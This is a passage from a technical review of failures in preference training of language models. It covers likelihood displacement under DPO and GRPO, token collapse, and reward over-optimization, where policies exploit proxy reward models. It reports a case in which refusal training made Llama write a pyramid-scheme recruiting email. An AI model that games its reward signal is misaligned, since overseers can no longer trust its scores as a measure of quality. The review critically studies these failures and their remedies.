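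The embedding account could be wrong, since a real network might not behave as if its hidden states were unconstrained, or the CHES score might fail to identify the harmful pairs. The account also includes part of the squeezing account. The loss of probability that squeezing causes across different contexts appears in Razin and colleagues' third theorem, as the term in which two different tokens have a positive coefficient. The two accounts are compatible to that extent.

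The explanations make different predictions about where the probability goes. In the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", pushing "Never" down with the hidden state fixed would move probability to "No", the most likely alternative, and "Yes" would lose probability. When the hidden state can also change, "Yes" gains at a rate of 194 despite starting at 5%. A researcher could test this by training on one pair of tokens and checking whether the most likely token gains or the one that aligns with $W_+ - W_-$. The contrast is less sharp for longer answers, because Razin and colleagues could not say in general which answers gain the most.

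### What a derivation can establish

The three-token example proves, without training a model, that a preferred answer can lose probability even when the label is correct, there is only one training pair, and each answer is a single token. In the terms of the previous section, the example shows that token geometry can cause the failure.

Derivations can also rule out explanations. If the hidden state is fixed, a preferred one-token answer can't lose probability when it is trained against a rejected token after the same prompt. Razin and colleagues saw such answers lose probability in real models, so something that the fixed-feature model leaves out must have contributed in those runs. Platt recommended this kind of exclusion, which here required both a theorem and an observation.

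Claims that the preferred answer's probability must fall deserve more suspicion. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a derivation that reaches this conclusion from the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the reference model's. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive, whatever the training. But this average covers everything the reference model writes, and preferred answers are a selected part of that, so their probability can still rise. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a full unit step of both pushes raises the preferred token from 30% to 56%, even though the average log-ratio over the reference model's samples is −0.17.

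None of these derivations shows that a cause operates in a real training run. The vectors in the "No" and "Never" example are invented, and less extreme ones would have produced a small effect or none. In a real network, an update that changes one hidden state also changes others, because they all depend on the same weights. Developers usually train on batches of many pairs and use optimizers such as Adam, which rescales the update for each parameter, so the actual step is not $C(g_+ - g_-)$. A run also consists of thousands of steps, and the gradients change throughout.

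These gaps can matter even in small experiments. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short texts, a setting designed to illustrate their formula. In two datasets, the preferred answer lost probability even though the measured gradients met the formula's condition for a rise. The researchers suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose to predict even the direction of the change.

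Even if a derivation's assumptions held exactly, other causes could also be at work. Shared words, aligned token vectors and squeezing can each lower a preferred answer's probability, and all three may occur in the same run. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have to change one of them and retrain, for example by selecting pairs with high or low CHES scores. Razin and colleagues do not claim that harmful displacement occurs in every case, and they note that developers have aligned many models successfully with DPO and related methods.

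## Controlled interventions on likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues used their one-token experiment to show that likelihood displacement can occur without many training examples or long answers. They also used it to test two other possible causes suggested in earlier papers, too little network capacity and the SFT stage.

### One prompt and one token

Each prompt presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it, and the answer is a single token. The researchers trained three models with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt at a time, using ten prompts for each pair of tokens. They discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, so unstable optimization can't explain the results. Even the smallest model, OLMo-1B, has about a billion parameters, far more than it needs to learn one preference between two tokens.

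Even after SFT, the preferred token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96. In a second set of runs, which skipped SFT, it fell by 0.10 to 0.99.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall after SFT | Fall without SFT | Tokens of different meaning that gained after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 | Yes |
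| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 | None notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 | Maybe, No, Never |

Displacement therefore does not require too little capacity or prior SFT either. A researcher could measure how much extra examples and tokens worsen it by starting from this experiment and adding them a few at a time.

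Each entry in the table is the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs. The probability often rose steeply at first and fell later. In four of the six settings after SFT, it was higher after 100 steps than at the start, so those runs did not end in displacement under the formal definition, which compares start and end.

The shift towards opposite meanings could also be brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points after five steps. By step 25, nearly all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, a harmless change of spelling. Stopping early would have produced a model that agreed with statements it was supposed to reject.

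Razin and colleagues explain the gains of opposite words by the direction $W_+ - W_-$, which can have a large component perpendicular to the preferred token's vector. They found that this component was longer than the parallel one in all six settings. That fits their explanation, but it was also longer in the three settings where only other spellings of the preferred word gained. When "Sure" was preferred over "Yes", "No" and "Never" gained, yet the perpendicular and parallel components were closest in length (0.71 against 0.67). A sharper test would compare each token's alignment with $W_+ - W_-$ to the probability it gained.

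### Choosing pairs by similarity

For ordinary preference data, Razin and colleagues varied the pairs and kept the training settings fixed. They ranked the pairs in two public datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by CHES score, the hidden-state similarity measure from their derivation. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each group.

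On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by severity of displacement in all the models. Preferred answers lost probability in the high-scoring groups and gained it in the low-scoring ones. The researchers repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and the inner product of the two answers' last hidden states. Neither predicted the severity of displacement. Preferred answers gained probability in almost every group chosen by these measures, which suggests that in such short runs the damage came from a minority of pairs.

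All the groups had the same number of pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the differences, but the length of the answers might. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer tends to be longer than the preferred one, with 564 tokens against 268 in one of the paper's examples and 425 against 210 in another. In one low-scoring example, the rejected answer has only 16 tokens and the preferred one has 508. Each extra token in a rejected answer adds another downward push, so ranking the pairs by a simple token count might have put the groups in the same order.

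The derivation sums over tokens, so it predicts that length matters. But a developer would want to know whether the CHES score adds any information beyond a token count, and neither of the comparison measures shows this. It would help to rank pairs by the difference in length alone, and to rank pairs of equal length by CHES.

### A model that learned to refuse less

It is hard to tell whether displacement has done any harm in long answers. Refusals are easier to check, because a judge model can sort answers into refusals and compliant answers. Razin and colleagues took about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals, and had each of two chat models write two answers to every prompt. They marked refusals as better than compliant answers and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind.

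The sole purpose of training on these pairs was to make the models refuse, but the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

Both models already refused most of the prompts, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on these pairs resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and after training on such pairs it wrote the email. When the researchers trained on the two-refusal pairs alone, refusals fell about as much as with the full dataset. This is strong evidence because every preferred answer in those pairs was a refusal. Pairs of two compliant answers had the same effect, but they are less informative because training on them already pushes up a compliant answer.

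Three changes to the training prevented the drop in refusals. One added an SFT term to the loss. Another replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs, in which people had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as compliant. The third kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table gives the change in the preferred answers' log-probability in nats (natural-log units).

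| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Gemma refused more often after filtering, even though filtering did not stop displacement. The log-probability of the preferred answers still fell by 45.7 nats, which divides the probability of those exact texts by about $10^{20}$. There are many ways to word a refusal, and each training pair contains at most two of them. The refusal rate depends on the total probability of all refusals, which can rise while the particular ones in the data become less likely.

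Filtering probably changed which responses gained probability. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tend to have high scores, so the filter mostly kept pairs with one of each. Training on these mixed pairs directly lowers the probability of compliant answers, and any probability the preferred refusals lose can go to other refusals. If this is right, a developer could get the same benefit by using labels to select mixed pairs, without computing any score.

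The filter also cut the dataset to about 18 pairs, so one pass in batches of 32 gave roughly one update instead of twelve. None of the four conditions used a random subset of the same size to show how much of the protection came from training less. Less training alone could explain why refusals didn't fall, but it is unlikely to explain why they rose. The gold condition has similar problems, since it changed who wrote the answers and also used a fifth of the learning rate.

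A successful remedy supports a diagnosis only if it would have failed had the diagnosis been wrong. By this standard, the success of the SFT term is weak evidence. The term directly raises the probability of the preferred refusals, so it would help whether that probability had been falling because of shared words, token vectors or squeezing.

### Editing the hidden states

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme failure, in which a model repeats a single token, by intervening inside the network. In the main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four answers about driving, ranked by how dangerous the consequences would be. The loss compared the answers' average log-probability per token and used no reference model. After 504 steps, the model gave the best answer the highest score in 99.5% of unseen lists, but the text it generated was little more than the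 fragment "textt" repeated.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the final hidden state at each position $t$ with that of the original model and split the difference in two:

$$h_t - h_t^{\mathrm{base}} = \bar b + r_t$$

The offset $\bar b$ is the average shift over many positions and answers, and $r_t$ is the remainder at one position. The offset was nearly the same for every prompt and very similar for preferred and rejected answers. In the four collapsed runs examined, adding it to the original model lowered the scores of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. A loss that depends only on the gap therefore did little to stop the offset from growing.

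When Li and colleagues added $\bar b$ alone to the original model's hidden states, the collapse token became the most likely one at almost every position they checked in the rejected answers. Adding $r_t$ alone rarely did this. When they injected the offset during generation, the untrained model collapsed on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length caused no collapse, which is evidence against the possibility that a large enough disturbance in any direction would break the model.

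In the reverse test, subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits reduced the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Subtracting only the boost to "textt" left 22% of outputs degenerate, because a rare Cyrillic token took its place. The offset therefore favoured a family of tokens, with "textt" ranked first.

These tests are convincing about what carries the collapse, but they intervene very close to the symptom. Adding $\bar b$ to the final hidden state amounts to shifting each token's logit by its own fixed amount. The researchers measured $\bar b$ in a model that kept choosing "textt", so it is not very surprising that adding it makes "textt" more likely.

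Another test changed the training itself. The researchers subtracted the current offset before computing the rejected answers' scores, so training could no longer lower those scores by turning the offset towards one token. The offset was still nearly as long as before, but it no longer favoured a single token, and the Llama-2 model did not collapse. A control run with supervised training alone also produced a shared offset, which raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. An offset can therefore form without preference training, but the preference loss affects how far it grows and which tokens it favours.

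The collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models, not just Llama-2, within six times the original training budget. Twelve settled on one token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Of the three exceptions, Llama-3.2-3B did not collapse within the full six-fold budget, and Li and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B for only half as long.

The squeezing effect does not predict these collapse tokens. It moves probability to the tokens that were already most likely, but the eventual collapse tokens typically began 17 to 39 nats below those. Even a 17-nat gap makes a token about 24 million times less likely. The embedding account fits better in outline, because it lets the hidden state move and favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of that movement. Most collapse tokens in the driving experiments had unusually long vectors, so a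 given shift in the hidden state raised their logits more. Long vectors aren't required, though, since Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf" on UltraFeedback.

The offset alone also does not explain how much probability was lost. In the main driving run, it would have lowered preferred answers by 65 nats per token, but training lowered them by only 21. The position-specific changes evidently counteracted it in part.

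### How far the loss keeps pushing

Standard DPO did not collapse in these experiments, even with three times the usual budget. Its reference model alone does not explain this. When Li and colleagues added a reference model to the per-token loss, which normally lacks one, the trained model still collapsed.

They attribute the difference to how far each loss keeps pushing the answers apart. The push weakens as the gap grows, falling to about 1% of its initial strength when $\beta$ times the gap reaches 5. The per-token loss with $\beta = 0.12$ therefore keeps pushing until the average gap is $5/0.12 \approx 42$ nats per token. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and an average of 182 tokens, its push nearly stops at $5/(0.1 \times 182) \approx 0.3$ nats per token.

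The next table compares models trained from Llama-2-7B on the same UltraFeedback pairs with different losses. SimPO is a published loss that also averages over tokens and has no reference model. The dose is the logit advantage the offset gives the collapse token, divided by the original model's preference for its own top token. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the original model's.

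| Loss | Stopping gap (nats per token) | Dose | Degenerate answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained, triple budget | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| Textbook DPO | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| Textbook DPO, triple budget | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

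Across 510 training checkpoints, no token took over most positions while its dose was below one. A dose above one was not always enough, since Llama-3.2-3B reached a dose of 2.75 and kept writing almost normally.

The damage in SimPO's first row is different. Few answers were repetitive, but many were strings of unrelated words, and the reward model nearly always preferred the original. Adding SimPO's offset to the untrained model did not reproduce this, so the offset can't be the whole explanation. The starting point also matters. When Li and colleagues used the SimPO paper's settings on a model that had already had SFT, it won 63% of comparisons at the normal budget and 34% at triple the budget, without collapsing at either.

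Their findings on collapse therefore apply mainly to losses that require very large gaps, and do not show that a shared offset causes the milder displacement seen under ordinary DPO. They also show that adding an SFT term does not always work as a remedy. On the driving data at triple budget, an SFT term still left 71% of the displaced probability on one token, although the same kind of term had protected refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. On UltraFeedback, the SFT term worked well, with a 64% win rate.

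Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, redesigned the loss on the basis of a different diagnosis. The KL penalty behind DPO is one member of a family:

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

KL corresponds to $f(t) = t\log t$. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a narrower objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Suppose $f$ has its minimum at some ratio $c \le 1$, and some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as any answer in it. Then every optimum of the narrower objective gives each answer in the dataset at most $c$ times its original probability. For KL, $c$ is $1/e$, so preferred and rejected answers both keep at most 37% of their original probability.

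Their proposed loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. This relaxes the bound so that answers in the dataset can keep their original probability, though they still can't exceed it. SquaredPO replaces DPO's constant $\beta$ with $\beta$ divided by each answer's ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If a preferred answer falls to half its original probability, its coefficient doubles, and the loss rises faster than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts and report less displacement than with DPO, at comparable quality.

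This doesn't confirm their diagnosis, because the new loss also stops pushing much sooner. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the preferred answer's probability stays fixed. DPO's push fades to about 1% once the rejected answer has lost 50 nats, whereas SquaredPO's fades to the same level after about 2.9 nats, when the rejected answer still has 6% of its original probability. Either change could reduce displacement. A fair comparison would include a DPO run that stops at the same gap. The proof concerns the optima of the narrower objective and doesn't show whether gradient descent would reach one of them.

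### Correct steps in wrong answers

GRPO has no fixed preference pairs, but it also trains the model to make some answers more likely and others less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that correct answers to maths questions sometimes lost probability or gained very little as a result. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. Their definition is looser than Razin and colleagues' because it includes small gains.

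In one experiment, researchers had a model write eight answers to each question, applied a single GRPO update and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. They then repeated the update from the same starting model with the penalties on wrong answers set to zero. For many questions, the log-probability of the correct answers now rose several times as much, so the penalties had been limiting the increase.

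Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B nevertheless scored worse when trained without any penalties, averaging 39.8% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when trained with them. As with the refusals, raising the probability of the training answers did not improve the model.

The trouble arises because GRPO penalizes the correct steps in a wrong answer as well as the mistakes. In one example, a model asked to count the odd primes below 30 lists the primes correctly, but then leaves 29 out of the odd ones and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in that answer equally, including the correct list. Deng and colleagues extended Razin and colleagues' third theorem to groups of answers and used it to score each token in a wrong answer by how much penalizing it should hurt the correct answers. The high-scoring tokens were often words from correct steps.

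Sparing the high-scoring tokens increased the likelihood gains of correct answers more than sparing the same number of random tokens did. It also raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points over ordinary GRPO, depending on the model and training data. The random control makes this a better test than the CHES filter in the refusal experiment, because both conditions used the same dataset and penalized the same number of tokens. However, high-scoring tokens may also have large gradients, in which case sparing them removes more of the total downward push than sparing random ones. A control matched for that total would rule out this explanation.

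For a single update, the mechanism looks essentially the same as in DPO: lowering the probability of one answer also lowers the probability of others whose hidden states overlap with it. Squeezing is worst when the model would hardly ever write the rejected answers, but the GRPO results show that this effect doesn't require such answers.

The evidence is weaker for longer runs with search agents, which are models that send queries to a search engine and read the results before answering. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the probability of correct answers while training these agents with GRPO. The probability stagnated at first, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120 while rewards were still rising. After that it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed.

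Overlap between right and wrong answers could explain the early decline. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that returned the same documents as the search in a correct answer, so GRPO was penalizing a good first step. Search results also contain text unlike the model's own, which makes the model less confident in what it writes next. According to the researchers, falling confidence strengthens the harmful gradients, which lower confidence further.

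Their remedy penalizes any fall in the probability of answers that scored at or above their group's average. Without the penalty, one model collapsed at around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. The effect grew with the weight, which is good evidence that falling probability is a step on the way to collapse. It is weak evidence about why the probability fell, because the penalty would counteract a fall from any cause.

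Other researchers attribute the collapse of search agents to a mismatch between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them, or to the extreme weights that the algorithm gives to unlikely wrong answers. Deng and colleagues object that neither explains why PPO is more stable on the same task. But PPO also lowers the probability of answers that score badly, so their own explanation must account for its stability too. PPO may be more stable because it estimates a value at each token, which would keep it from penalizing a good first search when the final answer is wrong. Until someone tests that, the collapse is best treated as a failure that may begin with the same overlap as in DPO but needs further causes to develop fully.

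## Simulated human judges and reward over-optimization

Researchers can measure likelihood displacement from a model's probabilities. But over-optimization is a gap between a score and true quality, so measuring it requires someone to judge the quality of many answers. For example, a team needs about 1,500 comparisons to show that people prefer one checkpoint's answers 52.5% of the time rather than 50%, and plotting a curve requires comparisons at many checkpoints.

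Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a model in place of human judges. Later experiments on the causes of over-optimization have copied their design, and much of the evidence therefore depends on how closely such models match human judgment.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took the six-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on contractors' rankings and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of the policy's answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized the policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy learns from the gold model's choices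 as an ordinary reward model learns from people's, but the researchers can compute the true score of any answer.

The researchers optimized for the proxy score using reinforcement learning (PPO with the KL penalty set to zero) and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n, the policy generates $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This involves no training, but the kept answers follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary answers. The KL divergence between the two distributions is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000.

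Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting policy's average gold reward to zero, they found that two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ governs the early gains, and $b$ governs how soon they turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero, which is at $d = a/2b$. The gold reward there is $a^2/4b$.

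With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ as sample values, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. Increasing to 60,000 samples lowers the reward only to 1.16. The whole gain would disappear at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. If $b$ were 0.1 instead, the peak would be twice as high and would occur at 25 nats.

The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, which is even more sensitive to $b$. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

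Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the shape of the curve than a good fit would be, but it is no evidence about the cause, because neither formula includes a cause.

### What changes the curve

Over-optimization was weaker with larger proxies. In the RL runs, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, while $b$ fell as the proxies grew.

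More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold reward than one pass, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a substantially better one. The benefit came from the extra comparisons, not the extra training steps.

A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. Its gold reward still peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues, who tested only these two sizes, had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

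Another candidate cause was a KL penalty that is too weak. In these experiments, the penalty's weight changed how far a run moved along the gold curve but not the curve itself, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used DPO to train story-writing policies on fresh pairs of answers that a judge model labelled throughout training. Of the five penalty weights ($\beta$) they tried, the smallest produced the highest gold ratings. A weak penalty lets a policy reach answers that the proxy scores wrongly, but it doesn't explain why those scores are wrong.

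### Five explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| The comparisons are too few or too noisy | More or cleaner labels raise the peak and delay the fall |
| The policy drifts away from the answers the reward model trained on | The reward model grows less accurate on the policy's current answers, and refitting it to them restores progress |
| Reward models with the same pretraining share errors | Combining several of them leaves part of the failure in place, and combining separately pretrained ones removes more |
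| The errors have a heavy tail | A few hugely overrated answers take over as the search widens, even if the typical error is small |
| The cause is not specific to separate reward models | DPO and similar methods show the same rise and fall |

The tail explanation, named in the title of Kwa and colleagues' paper *Catastrophic Goodhart*, is easiest to understand by comparison with a harmless case. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that expected quality then always rises with the proxy score, though by less than the score does. If quality and error have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of expected quality.

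Suppose instead that the proxy scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right and overrates the remaining one by 10 points, regardless of its quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, best-of-10 gains 1.52 points of true quality and best-of-100 gains 2.27. Best-of-1,000 gains only 1.37, because 63% of the time the pool contains an overrated answer, which then scores highest. If the errors have a truly heavy tail, so that a wider search keeps finding larger ones, expected quality eventually falls back to its level without selection.

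Gao and colleagues expected most of the decline in their experiments to come from answers outside the proxy's training distribution. But their proof rules out only well-behaved noise as a cause, and they acknowledge that errors with some other distribution could also make quality fall.

On the last explanation, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2024 study led by Rafailov that found the same inverted U in DPO-type training, so the failure does not require a separate reward model. Poor data and drift could still be causes, since DPO learns from the same comparisons and its log-probability ratios act as a reward. Likelihood displacement might also account for some of the decline under DPO, in which case two different failures would be producing similar curves.

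### What more comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues concluded that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed.

The theory treats optimization as choosing from a pool of all possible answers. Each answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the pool is suitable, and the policy picks a suitable answer using the $M$ comparisons.

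Two limits apply. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of a starting policy chosen without regard to reward can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The comparisons set the other limit, because they involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and they reveal nothing about the rest. The best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Putting the limits together gives

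$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and 10,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 3.3, and the bound stops rising at 5.3 nats. A million comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.5. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of the limit.

A limit on the gain does not imply a decline, though. The proxy in that second proof scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Expected proxy score and expected gold reward are therefore equal for every policy, so a policy with a higher expected proxy score also has a higher expected gold reward. With such a proxy, scarce data would produce a plateau. Quality can fall only if the proxy's highest scores are higher than the evidence supports.

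Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on $M$ using a Llama-based gold model with 70 billion parameters. Their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt.

For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the researchers could not distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$ because the two are almost linearly related over the range tested. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones, the fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%. The researchers fitted only the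 dependence on $M$, so the experiment did not test the full law in $M$ and $K$.

The larger datasets also had more prompts and more training steps. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The proxies trained for one pass in batches of 600, so they took one training step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Gao and colleagues' repeated passes are some evidence that the extra steps don't explain the improvement, but the greater variety of prompts could account for much of it. Varying the number of prompts while holding $M$ fixed would show how much.

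### Several reward models at once

If a reward model makes mistakes because its data leave some scores undetermined, a second model trained on the same data should make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) with groups of five proxy reward models. The models in each group started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same comparisons, and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer.

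The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose one answer scores 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, and another scores 1.3 from every model. The first answer wins on average, 1.6 to 1.3, because one model scored it 4.0. It loses under the two more cautious rules, where the second answer still scores 1.3, because its lowest score is 0.9 and subtracting half the variance from its average leaves 0.88.

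In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule over-optimized, even when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. Simple averaging did over-optimize with the flipped labels. For proxies with 44 million parameters, the ensembles improved final gold reward over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

Over-optimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

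When the policy trained against the ensemble's average score with clean labels, the variance among the five models' scores almost tripled. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times, but only by 20% when the score included a penalty for disagreement. Optimization evidently led the policy to answers that only some of the models overrated. Those errors can't come from anything the five models have in common, so the most likely source is comparisons that don't fully determine the scores.

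For the same reason, the experiment can't detect shared errors. If all five models overrate a confident tone, they agree, so neither cautious rule lowers the score. Eisenstein and colleagues state a more guarded conclusion in the title of their paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. The PPO runs that still over-optimized without a KL penalty are consistent with that conclusion, although five models may also be too few to expose every error the models don't share.

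### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

A reward model usually trains on answers from the SFT model, and the policy then moves away from that model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to correct for this without collecting any new answers or labels. They retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write:

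$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times.

In a small demonstration, each "answer" was a point on a plane and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model ranked its answers less and less accurately, and the true reward began to fall. Reweighting restored the accuracy near the policy's current position and allowed the policy to improve again. Drift can therefore cause over-optimization, but it did so here because the network was too small to fit the true reward everywhere at once. Given enough data, a reward model able to represent the true reward exactly would need no correction. The drift explanation thus depends on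 the reward model's limitations, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models over-optimize less.

The experiments with language models are harder to interpret because the full method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the SFT model and resets parts of the optimizer. The researchers tested these changes separately on a summarization task, with one run each. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the policy's summary above a reference summary.

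| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained in win rate. That run kept the original reward model and let the policy move further from the answers the reward model had trained on. If such drift had already been seriously harming the policy, the win rate should have fallen. It rose instead, which suggests that the KL penalty was limiting ordinary PPO's performance. In separate runs with three seeds, the win rates of PPO and the full method had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, so the remaining 4.2 points are suggestive at best.

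It is also doubtful how much the importance weights contributed. These weights can be extremely uneven, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 in the language-model runs. At that setting, a pair whose combined probability has fallen by a factor of $e^{100}$ still counts about 90% as much as one whose probability hasn't changed. Exponents up to thirty times larger gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no trend as the exponent increased, while PPO's win rate in the same comparison was 64.4%.

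Each newly trained reward model may make somewhat different mistakes from the last, in which case switching models would work like an ensemble spread over time. Retraining with equal weights would test this.

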